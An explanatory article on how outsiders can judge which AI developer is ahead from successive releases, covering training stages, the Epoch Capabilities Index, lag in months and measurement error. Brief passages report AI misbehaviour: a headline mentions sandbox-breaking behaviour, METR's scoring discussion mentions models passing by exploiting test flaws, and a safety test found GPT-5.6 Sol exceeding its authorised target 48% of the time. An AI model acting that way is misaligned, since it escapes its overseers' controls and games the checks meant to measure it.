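# Judging which AI developer is ahead from successive model releases

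## What a model release is and what "ahead" can mean

In a model release, an AI developer lets people outside the company use a model it has trained. Most of the models competing for first place are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They take in text, images or code and produce text or code. People use them through apps such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests for a fee. The developer usually publishes test scores with the release, along with a model card, a short document describing the model and its performance.

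Investors, governments and rival firms want to know which developer is ahead. Companies rarely disclose what they have in training or how well it is going, so outsiders have to judge mostly from the sequence of public releases. This is harder than it looks, because releases differ considerably in what went into them, and because "ahead" can refer to the products on sale or to the laboratories behind them, today or a year from now.

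### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers run enormous quantities of text through a network whose parameters start out random. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The algorithm lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. This value is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the correct token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Pretraining a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces the base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

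Post-training covers all later training of that base model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader, which may be a set of software tests or another model, scores the attempt. The algorithm then makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can repeat this on the same base model many times, with new tasks each time. Gemma 4, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download, went through both pretraining and post-training. Google mentions pretraining on more than 140 languages, and its sample code loads a version with the suffix "it", short for instruction-tuned.

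Distillation trains one model (the student), usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers. If the same developer owns both models, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Google's Gemini Team used distillation for the smaller models in the generation described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A developer can also train on a rival's finished answers without the rival's cooperation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic now defends its Claude models against rivals who do this without permission. A follower's good score may therefore come partly from training on the leader's outputs.

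Scores also depend on a setting chosen when the model is run. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much, so the same model can have several scores on one test. TecAdmin (2026), a software site that compiled the releases of November 2026 from the vendors' own pages, lists three effort levels for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and five for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Most results on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page come from each model's highest setting, but Carbon's 41.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 comes from medium effort, so Carbon might score higher at another setting.

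### Four kinds of successor release

A successor release is a model that a developer presents as following an earlier one. Version numbers are a poor guide to what changed because each company numbers its models as it pleases.

Some successors have a new base model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemma 4 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) uses the same wording for its November 2025 flagship. Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, probably has a new base model too. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson described it as larger than the company's earlier Pro models. A larger network suggests a new base, but the spokesperson did not say the model had one.

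Further post-training of an old base is quicker than pretraining a new one. The full entry for model dependencies in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reads "Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash." "Based on" most naturally means more post-training, although it could also cover extra pretraining of the same network. The entries for the two models in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, are only 20 days apart, which fits with post-training. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, was itself developed from what Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) calls the "Gemini 3 Flash reasoning foundation".

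The best documented distilled successor is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Clear examples from 2026 are hard to find. GPT-6.2 Sol is a natural candidate. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models' FrontierCode 2.0 scores differ by no more than half a point, although Sol costs roughly 80% less. But price and score alone don't establish distillation, because a developer can also get a cheap, strong model by giving a small base model a lot of reinforcement learning.

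Finally, a developer can keep the same network and change what surrounds it. Anthropic did this when it revised the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5 so that they blocked fewer harmless requests. It also sells one network under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable is open to all users and passes risky cybersecurity and biology requests to an older Opus model, while Mythos answers them itself and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at a computer terminal, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Since both use the same network, the difference presumably comes from the safeguards or from chance. OpenAI has a comparable product, Astra for Law, which it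 describes as a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra. It outscores the standard version on a test of legal assignments.

A developer's wording may leave unclear how a new model relates to an earlier one. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, introduced Carbon as "Building on Gemini 4 Argon", in a statement carried in Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. That could mean more training of Argon's network, or a different network from the same research programme. In late November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon.

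### Three meanings of "ahead"

Released standing is how a developer's best public model compares with its rivals' best public models. Anyone can check it once people agree on a test. Underlying standing is how a developer's current ability to produce strong models compares with that of its rivals. It depends on staff, chips, data, accumulated methods and finished models the developer has not released. Expected standing is a forecast of either one for a later date, and it should name a developer and give the probability that it will be ahead.

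Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, are compared on a test where higher scores are better. Alder's best public model came out last week and scores 60, and Alder has no better model internally. Birch's best public model is six months old and scores 57, but Birch has a finished successor that scores 64 in internal tests and is waiting for safety checks. Alder has just opened a data centre that will let it train its next base model with three times as much computing power as Birch can use.

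Alder leads by three points in released standing, while Birch leads by four in underlying standing. A forecaster who knew all of this might think Alder's chips and Birch's present advantage roughly cancel out, and give each an even chance of being ahead a year from now.

Now suppose that Birch releases its model. Its released standing rises by seven points in a day, from three behind to four ahead. Its underlying standing does not change, because the company can do nothing on the day of the release that it could not do the day before. Outsiders' estimates of that underlying standing do change, and should change most for those who had not suspected that the model existed, while a Birch employee learns only the release date.

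### October and November 2026

Google entered the autumn of 2026 behind its rivals. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the company missed the date and then dropped the model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon on 30 September, and The Korea Times described the model as a bid to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Argon opened to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October. Over the next five weeks, all three companies released new flagships.

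| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, preview | Selected cybersecurity partners |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | General public |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, preview | Selected cybersecurity professionals |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | General public |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Paying developers and top-tier subscribers |
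| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Paying developers and subscribers |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Developers and subscribers |

Reports give different dates for Carbon's release because it came out in two stages. Google DeepMind announced it in a post on 28 October and at first gave access only to a small group of security specialists. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reproduced that post. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) and TecAdmin both date the general release to 10 November. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* quotes Pichai's message that Carbon "is rolling out today".

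Whether Google was ever ahead depends on whether a model counts from its preview or from its general release. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, on which Google's Carbon scored 59 at its preview, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* concluded that Google might finally have caught up. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then entered the index at 65, one day before the public could use Carbon. If previews count, first place passed from Anthropic to Google and back within a fortnight, but if only models on general sale count, Anthropic held it throughout on these figures. By 18 November, the 61 that Google reported for Neon ranked only third, though 59 had been the record three weeks earlier.

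OpenAI replied with results from other tests. It put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. It also claimed a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science, nine points above GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had published 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra on that test, so the new model should score about 77%, a little above both Fable and Mythos, if the two companies tested in the same way. In Anthropic's own table, Carbon beats Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. All of these figures come from vendors, and even if they are accurate, they do not rank the models in one consistent order. The order changes again if cost counts. The lead may hardly matter for everyday work. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most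 purposes.

Google's ability to build models probably did not overtake Anthropic's on 28 October and fall behind again on 9 November, because research staff, data centres and methods do not change that much in twelve days. The companies had been working on these models for some time, and the top position changed in large part because of the order in which they finished testing and opened access. The events are consistent with a steady Anthropic lead, but also with two or three developers being so close that each new release took first place.

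### From a release to a judgement

Four steps lead from a new model to a view of its developer: score, comparison, explanation and forecast.

A score is the result of running a model on a set of tasks at a given effort level and in a given harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. Comparing models' scores can give a score gap, the difference in points on one date, or a lag, the number of months the follower takes to reach a score after the leader does. On 9 November the gap between Fable 5.2 and Carbon was six points. Converting that gap into months requires a record of how fast scores have been rising.

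Explanation asks why the gap has the size it has. A simple way to write the problem is

score of a release = developer's underlying level + release-specific variation,

where the last term collects whatever is due to this release's timing, base model or tuning. For Alder the sum is 60 = 60 + 0. For Birch, before its new release, it is 57 = 64 − 7, since its public model is old and its better one is still waiting. Alder's visible lead of three points is therefore a deficit of four in underlying level plus seven points of timing. Outsiders see only the three. To split it they need other evidence, such as the developer's past releases, signs of whether two models share a base, and disclosures about models that are not yet public.

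A forecast attaches a probability to a checkable claim, such as that Google will have the highest-scoring public model on a named index in November 2027. Suppose a forecaster had put that at 30% before Carbon's preview. Carbon's score of 59 was a reason to raise the estimate, and Anthropic's 65 twelve days later was a reason to lower it. How much to change the estimate each time depends on how much of the result the forecaster had already expected and how much of a lead usually remains after a year.

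## Benchmark indices and the lag in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each one can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. An index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models from 2023 onwards on a single scale. This makes it better suited than most indices to working out how many months separate two developers.

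### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Google DeepMind funded the work and two of the authors work there, so one of the ranked developers had a hand in designing the ranking. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

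On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, models with capabilities of 2, 2.5 and 3 should score 50%, 73% and 88%, while models at 4 and 4.5 should score 98% and 99%. The same half-unit of capability raises the score by 23 percentage points between 2 and 2.5 but by only one point between 4 and 4.5, a difference that noise can easily hide.

The method compares models across the whole range by relying on models that took several benchmarks. Suppose models A and B take an easy test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and score 50% and 88%. The formula puts A at 0 and B at 2. B also takes a hard test with slope 1 and scores 27%, so the hard test is one unit above B, at 3. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, which puts it at 3 as well, three units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

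With real data the slopes are unknown too and the scores are noisy, so the method needs far more overlap. After dropping models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The calculation does not use release dates, so the steady rise in capability they found was not built into the method.

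The scores alone don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. The predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty goes up by 5, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

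An ECI score means little by itself, but differences between scores are comparable, so a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people.

Epoch recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Claude Opus 4.5 scored just under 150 in Epoch's May 2026 table and 152 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which dates from after the best score reached 173. Scores are safest to compare when they come from the same edition of the index.

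### Points and months

On a chart of scores against dates, the score gap between two developers is the vertical distance and the lag is the horizontal distance. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues converted the gap into a lag. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's original scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives 0.36 years, or a little over four months, and Ho and colleagues concluded that several leading developers were probably only months apart.

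Converting a gap in points into months depends on the pace of progress, which has changed. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and the usual figure for the pace since then is 15 points a year. Epoch AI later estimated 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. A gap of five points equals a lag of four months at 15 points a year and ten months at 6. If every developer's pace doubles, a follower's lag in months halves even though the gap in points stays the same.

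### One model measured two ways

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 September 2026 and it scores 160. How far behind is it?

One way to measure the lag is by first passage, the date on which some model first reached the same score. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June 2026 that Epoch scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 160 and the newer Claude Fable 5 at 161. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, so the lag is about 4.3 months.

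A trend line that starts at GPT-5's score of 150 on 7 August 2025 and rises 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, gives another answer. It reaches 160, the new model's score, after eight months, in early April 2026, which is 4.8 months before the new model's release. The gap in points gives the same lag, because the line is at 166 on 1 September, six points above the new model, and six divided by 1.25 is 4.8. The line was a good guide to the real frontier at that time, since Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives exactly 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which topped the index that September.

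The two answers are close, but neither is reliable to the decimal places given. The first-passage lag depends on the exact score of one older model. In the table behind an analysis that ended on 28 May 2026, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.35, with a 90% interval from 155.8 to 167.5. At that score, it did not reach 160, so the first model to do so would be Claude Fable 5, from June, and the lag would be three months at most. A difference of two-thirds of a point, far less than the uncertainty in the score, shortens the lag by more than a month.

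The lag also depends on the starting date. It can be counted from the day the leader first reached 160 or from the last day the leader was no better than 160. On the June figures, the first date is 23 April and the second is the day before Fable 5 came out. The difference is largest after the same model has led for a long time, as GPT-4 did for about a year.

The trend line avoids these jumps, but it assumes that progress was steady and that the line is in the right place. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 gives a lag of 4.2 months. With the same slope, the lag is 5.6 months if the line starts from OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024, and 3.6 months if it starts from o1-mini, which scored 136.6 three months earlier. The starting model matters more here than the slope, because a starting model that scored unusually well raises the whole line. A line fitted through all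 the record-setting models would depend less on any one of them.

A trend line can also give a negative lag, when a model scores above what the trend predicted for its release date. The lowest possible lag by first passage is zero, which is the leader's. First passage is the natural choice for a claim about actual products ("this model matches what OpenAI sold in April"). The trend line is better for comparing several developers over time, since one doubtful score won't change everybody's lag at once.

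### Why the date of measurement matters

Between releases, a developer's best score stays the same while the trend line keeps rising, so the developer's lag grows by one month every month, however well its unreleased work is going. When it releases a better model, the lag immediately drops by the number of points gained divided by 1.25.

The scores in Epoch's May 2026 table are enough to calculate the lag for individual developers. The lags below cover 1 January to 28 May 2026 and use a line that starts at GPT-5 and rises 15 points a year. Meta's score before April comes from an earlier Epoch table, which lists Llama 4 Maverick at 132.7. Moonshot is the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

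| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Average (months) | On 28 May (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.7, with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March | 2.6, just before 5 February | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Google | 1.1, with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February | 4.4, on 28 May | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.8, with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February | 6.1, just before 5 February | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Moonshot | 7.1, with Kimi K2.5 on 27 January and K2.6 on 20 April | 9.8, just before 20 April | 8.3 | 8.4 |
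| Meta | 3.9, with Muse Spark on 8 April | 21.9, just before 8 April | 15.0 | 5.6 |

Even OpenAI is behind the line throughout, because the line starts from a record-setting model and is therefore a little high. The differences between developers' lags are more informative than the lags themselves.

The order changed quickly in February. On the 4th, OpenAI was ahead of Google, and Google was well ahead of Anthropic. On the 5th, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models, and Anthropic moved past Google. On the 19th, Gemini 3.1 Pro took Google from third to first. By 5 March, OpenAI was first again and Anthropic was third again. Someone who checked the index only once in February could have correctly reported any of three rankings, depending on the day.

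A new release does not always reduce a developer's lag. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, but it scored 156.3, slightly below the 156.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google's lag kept growing. This is hardly evidence that Google's progress has slowed, because Flash models are its smaller, cheaper line.

Release timing alone can change which developer is ahead, even when both are equally able. Suppose the two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each release a model every six months, and every model is exactly one month behind the trend on the day it comes out. If Birch's releases fall three months after Alder's, Alder leads by three months for half of the cycle and Birch leads by three months for the other half.

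Comparing lags just after each developer's own release, or averaging them over a full release cycle, removes this effect. OpenAI ranked first, Google second and Anthropic third in early 2026 by both the smallest lag and the average. But an average can become outdated. Meta's 15 months reflects a year in which it released nothing competitive, and by the end of May it was a poor description of the company. In contrast, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 arrived with almost the same lag, so a forecaster could reasonably expect the next Kimi model to be about seven months behind too.

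### Chinese models and open-weight models

Epoch AI used similar methods to compare Chinese and American models, with data to December 2025. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal and left out the earliest model on each side because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. The 14-month maximum comes from the wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, which ended in May 2024.

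Seven months is the average daily lag, so it includes the wait between releases. If a follower released a model every six months, and each was four months behind the leader at release, its lag would rise from four months to ten before the next release and average seven. That average would overstate how far its engineers were behind the leader.

At that time, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the May 2026 table, Kimi K2.5, released 9.4 months after o3, scores slightly above it, and Kimi K2.6, released 8.4 months after GPT-5, scores slightly above GPT-5. These lags are longer than the seven-month mean partly because the Chinese model must score higher, and a near-tie doesn't count.

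Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, while the leading American models are closed. Epoch's two comparisons of open-weight and closed models therefore largely overlap with a comparison of Chinese and American models.

| Published | Period | Average lag | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), reported as 3 | 7 points (0 to 14) |
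| Mid-2026 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight developers are falling behind. The newer figure is well inside the interval around the older one, and the two periods are very different in length. The gap also sometimes closed completely in the earlier period. For example, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap reopened only when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

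Epoch also changed how it averaged the lag. In 2025 it measured the horizontal distance between the open and closed lines at each score level and averaged over the levels. In 2026 it averaged over calendar days, as in the comparison with China. An average over levels gives a small improvement little weight even if it went unmatched for a year, while an average over days counts each of those days.

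The treatment of near-ties has a larger effect than any of this. In 2026 Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months instead of four. The score gap implies a similar lag, since eight points at 15 points a year is 6.4 months. The four-month figure is best read as the shortest lag that the data support with some confidence.

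Both figures may be too low for other reasons. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. The lag also depends on the subject. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity.

One way to measure a lag without an index is to mark a threshold at every five percentage points on a benchmark, then count the months between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. If OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model past some threshold, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model past it, on 20 January 2025, the lag at that threshold is 4.3 months. Averaging over many thresholds and benchmarks gives an overall lag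 without needing a single scale of capability. The benchmark's owner must have tested all the important models promptly, because an untested model might have crossed first. Five percentage points also represent much more progress near the top of a benchmark than in the middle.

Under this definition, the 4.3-month lag can be assigned to September 2024, as the time open-weight models would take to reach o1-preview's level, or to January 2025, as the age of that level when they reached it. Only the second version can be kept up to date, because the first lag is unknown until open-weight models catch up. Under the first version, leaving out the recent levels that open-weight models have not yet matched makes the latest lags look shorter than they will turn out to be.

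### The scores in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported that Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the frontier than Google had been since February. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Lee had earlier given Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The two-point difference between editions equals 1.6 months on the trend line, about the same as the gap between some of the leading developers. Lee also found that the order varied by task, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

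The November flagships then raised the top score by several points. On 26 November the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, citing Epoch's index, that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174. Epoch's own pages are broadly consistent with this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six models, including "the two that top our ECI", evidently the two in the title. The best score listed on Epoch's page for Claude Opus 4.5 is 173, and the one-point difference could easily come from rounding or a recalculation. Comparing Argon's 166 with these scores would not show Google's current position, because Google has since released Carbon and Neon.

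A score of 174 is well above the trend line from GPT-5, which reaches only about 169 in mid-November 2026, so both companies were roughly four months ahead of it. Progress may have sped up again, or the index may have drifted upwards as Epoch added results. Either way, a forecaster who kept using the old line would give both leaders a negative lag and make every follower look closer to the frontier than it was.

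In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score on the ECI. The lag by first passage was eight days, the time between their two November releases. A tie on the ECI may not hold on other indices. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum effort setting, while the top models are level at 62 at the next setting down.

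## How far test scores can be trusted to rank developers

For much of 2026, only a few points on the Epoch Capabilities Index separated the leading developers, and measurement errors can be that large. Some of the error is chance. The rest comes from decisions about how to run and score tests and which results to publish, and Epoch's error intervals leave out most of this second kind of error.

### How likely a two-point lead is to be real

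In a table with data to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 (interval 151.54 to 158.38) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.03 (interval 148.95 to 156.95). The table does not give a confidence level, but it is almost certainly 90%. Epoch AI labels the same columns as 90% intervals in its September 2026 table, and its *Methodology* defines the current interval as the 5th to the 95th percentile.

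In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation is the width of a 90% interval divided by 3.29. That gives 2.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.4 for GPT-5.2. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is √(2.1² + 2.4²), or 3.2 points. Gemini's lead of 1.96 points is therefore 0.61 standard deviations. For someone who knew nothing else about the models, the chance that Gemini was really ahead was about 73%.

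The errors in the two models' scores are correlated because the models took many of the same benchmarks. If Epoch AI underestimates a benchmark's difficulty, it also underestimates the models that took it, so both scores come out too low and the gap between them barely changes. The fixed points of the scale have a similar effect. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 with no uncertainty, so an error in the distance between them stretches or squeezes the whole scale. A 10% stretch would add 0.4 points to Gemini's score but only 0.2 to its lead.

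Errors that the models share make a lead more believable than the separate intervals suggest. If ρ is the correlation between the errors,

variance of the gap = 2.1² + 2.4² − 2ρ × 2.1 × 2.4.

The chance that Gemini was ahead rises to 81% if ρ is 0.5 and to 91% if ρ is 0.8. ρ can't be calculated from the separate intervals. Anyone with Epoch's full set of simulated scores could skip the formula and count how often Gemini scores higher.

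Google's lead was gone in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06 and GPT-5.2 at 153.31. The table also gives 155.07 to GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5.2 but which had no score in the earlier table. The best estimate of who led at the end of 2025 therefore switched from Google to OpenAI months later, partly because Epoch had tested one more model, something an interval around Gemini's score could not have allowed for.

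The intervals for the leading models in the September table are about six points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The chance that a lead is real then depends on its size as follows.

| Lead in points | In months, at 15 points a year | Chance it is real if errors are independent | Chance it is real if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 65% | 71% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 78% | 87% |
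| 3 | 2.4 | 88% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 98% | over 99% |

Random noise is thus a good explanation for a one-month lead but not for a four-month lead, which could still come from how the tests were run.

### Harnesses and marking rules

On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another on the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained both results. The lower score came from a harness that is the same for every developer, and the higher one from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. Comparing the 99.9% with a rival's score from the shared harness would credit OpenAI's model with 37 points that came from the change of harness.

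Running models in a common harness is the better way to compare them, but the harness may suit one developer's model better than another's. Customers usually buy a model and its software together, and Artificial Analysis (2026) compares these packages in its Coding Agent Index. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code both scored 62. The two products tied, but either model might be ahead if both ran in the same harness.

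The same index shows how much a model's lead depends on the choice of tests. Astra beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by seven points overall, mostly because it scored 56% on Terminal-Bench v4.0 and Sol scored 37%. On DeepSWE, another component of the index, Sol scored higher, 72% to 68%.

Scores also depend on less visible test settings. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to average out chance. Its average for one model, 0.55, disagreed with results from elsewhere. Epoch AI suspected the evaluation settings but could not trace the cause, because testers often don't report their prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. More computing time per answer can also change a model's apparent strengths. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared two such settings of GPT-5.4 and found that the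 higher setting improved its science score by 7.8 percentage points more than its coding score would predict.

A distorted result moves the ECI more on some benchmarks than on others. By Epoch AI's slopes, a model that rises from 145 to 150 on the index should go from 48% to 72% on the original ARC-AGI but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Five extra percentage points from a better harness would therefore look like one ECI point of capability on ARC-AGI and two and a half on WeirdML. Combining the result with others in the index dilutes the error, unless the harness helps on many of them.

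The scoring rule can matter more than the harness. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs. An evaluator has to decide, for example, whether to count a run as a success if the model passes by exploiting a flaw in the test. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If a doubling still corresponds to about five ECI points, as it did when Epoch launched the index, the choice of rule changes the result by 23 points, or a year and a half of progress. That conversion is doubtful for such long tasks, but no plausible conversion would make the difference small. A ranking by time horizon is meaningful only if every model was scored by the same rule.

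### When the index changes

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro were both on sale by late April 2026. Epoch AI scored them at 156.6 and 159.35 in its May table, a gap of 2.8 points, and at 154.61 and 161.71 in its September table, a gap of 7.1. At 15 points a year, OpenAI's lead grew from 2.2 months to 5.7 without a new model from either company. Google's lag behind the trend line on 28 May was 4.4 months using the scores available then, but 6.0 months using the later ones.

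New benchmark results probably explain much of this, and a change in Epoch's calculation may explain some of it. The later figures use more evidence and are the better estimate. But the gap was revised by 4.3 points, which is more than many of the leads people read off the index on release day.

Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from a smaller set of tests and replaces some of them with each new version. Version 4.2, published in early September 2026, ranked Meta third among laboratories, followed by SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI), Moonshot, Z.AI and Google (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Some users complained that the old version had put GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol, and suspected that the company had rushed out a new one to give the result people expected. The suspicion may be unfair, since a test that cannot detect an obvious improvement may well need replacing.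 But if a company revises its index because a ranking looks wrong, the new ranking is weaker evidence for the result people expected.

A more systematic check is to remove doubtful benchmarks and see what changes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models from Epoch's public collection and used it to measure how fast AI prices are falling. Ten older benchmarks link the early models to the recent ones. Of the nine that Zhu could test, six gave different scores for newer models than for older ones of the same estimated ability, as would happen if their questions had leaked into training data.

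Leaving out those six hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. The distances between models were much less stable. Under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, the part of the price decline that came from rising capability fell by about half. A lag in months depends on those distances, so a benchmark set can be good enough to rank models and still give the wrong lag. A correlation across hundreds of models is also weak evidence about the order at the top, because swapping first and third place would barely change the correlation.

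### Which results reach the public

Developers choose which results to publish on a launch page. Google's table for Gemini 3 showed it leading on 19 benchmarks. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with praise from ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt and results from a safety test that OpenAI had written. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The published results may all be correct, but the comparison can still be misleading if the company left out other tests it ran.

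Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have equally good models and Alder runs 20 tests on both. Chance and small differences in emphasis make the gap between their scores vary from test to test, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of four percentage points. If Alder publishes only its five best comparisons, it will show an average lead of nearly five points.

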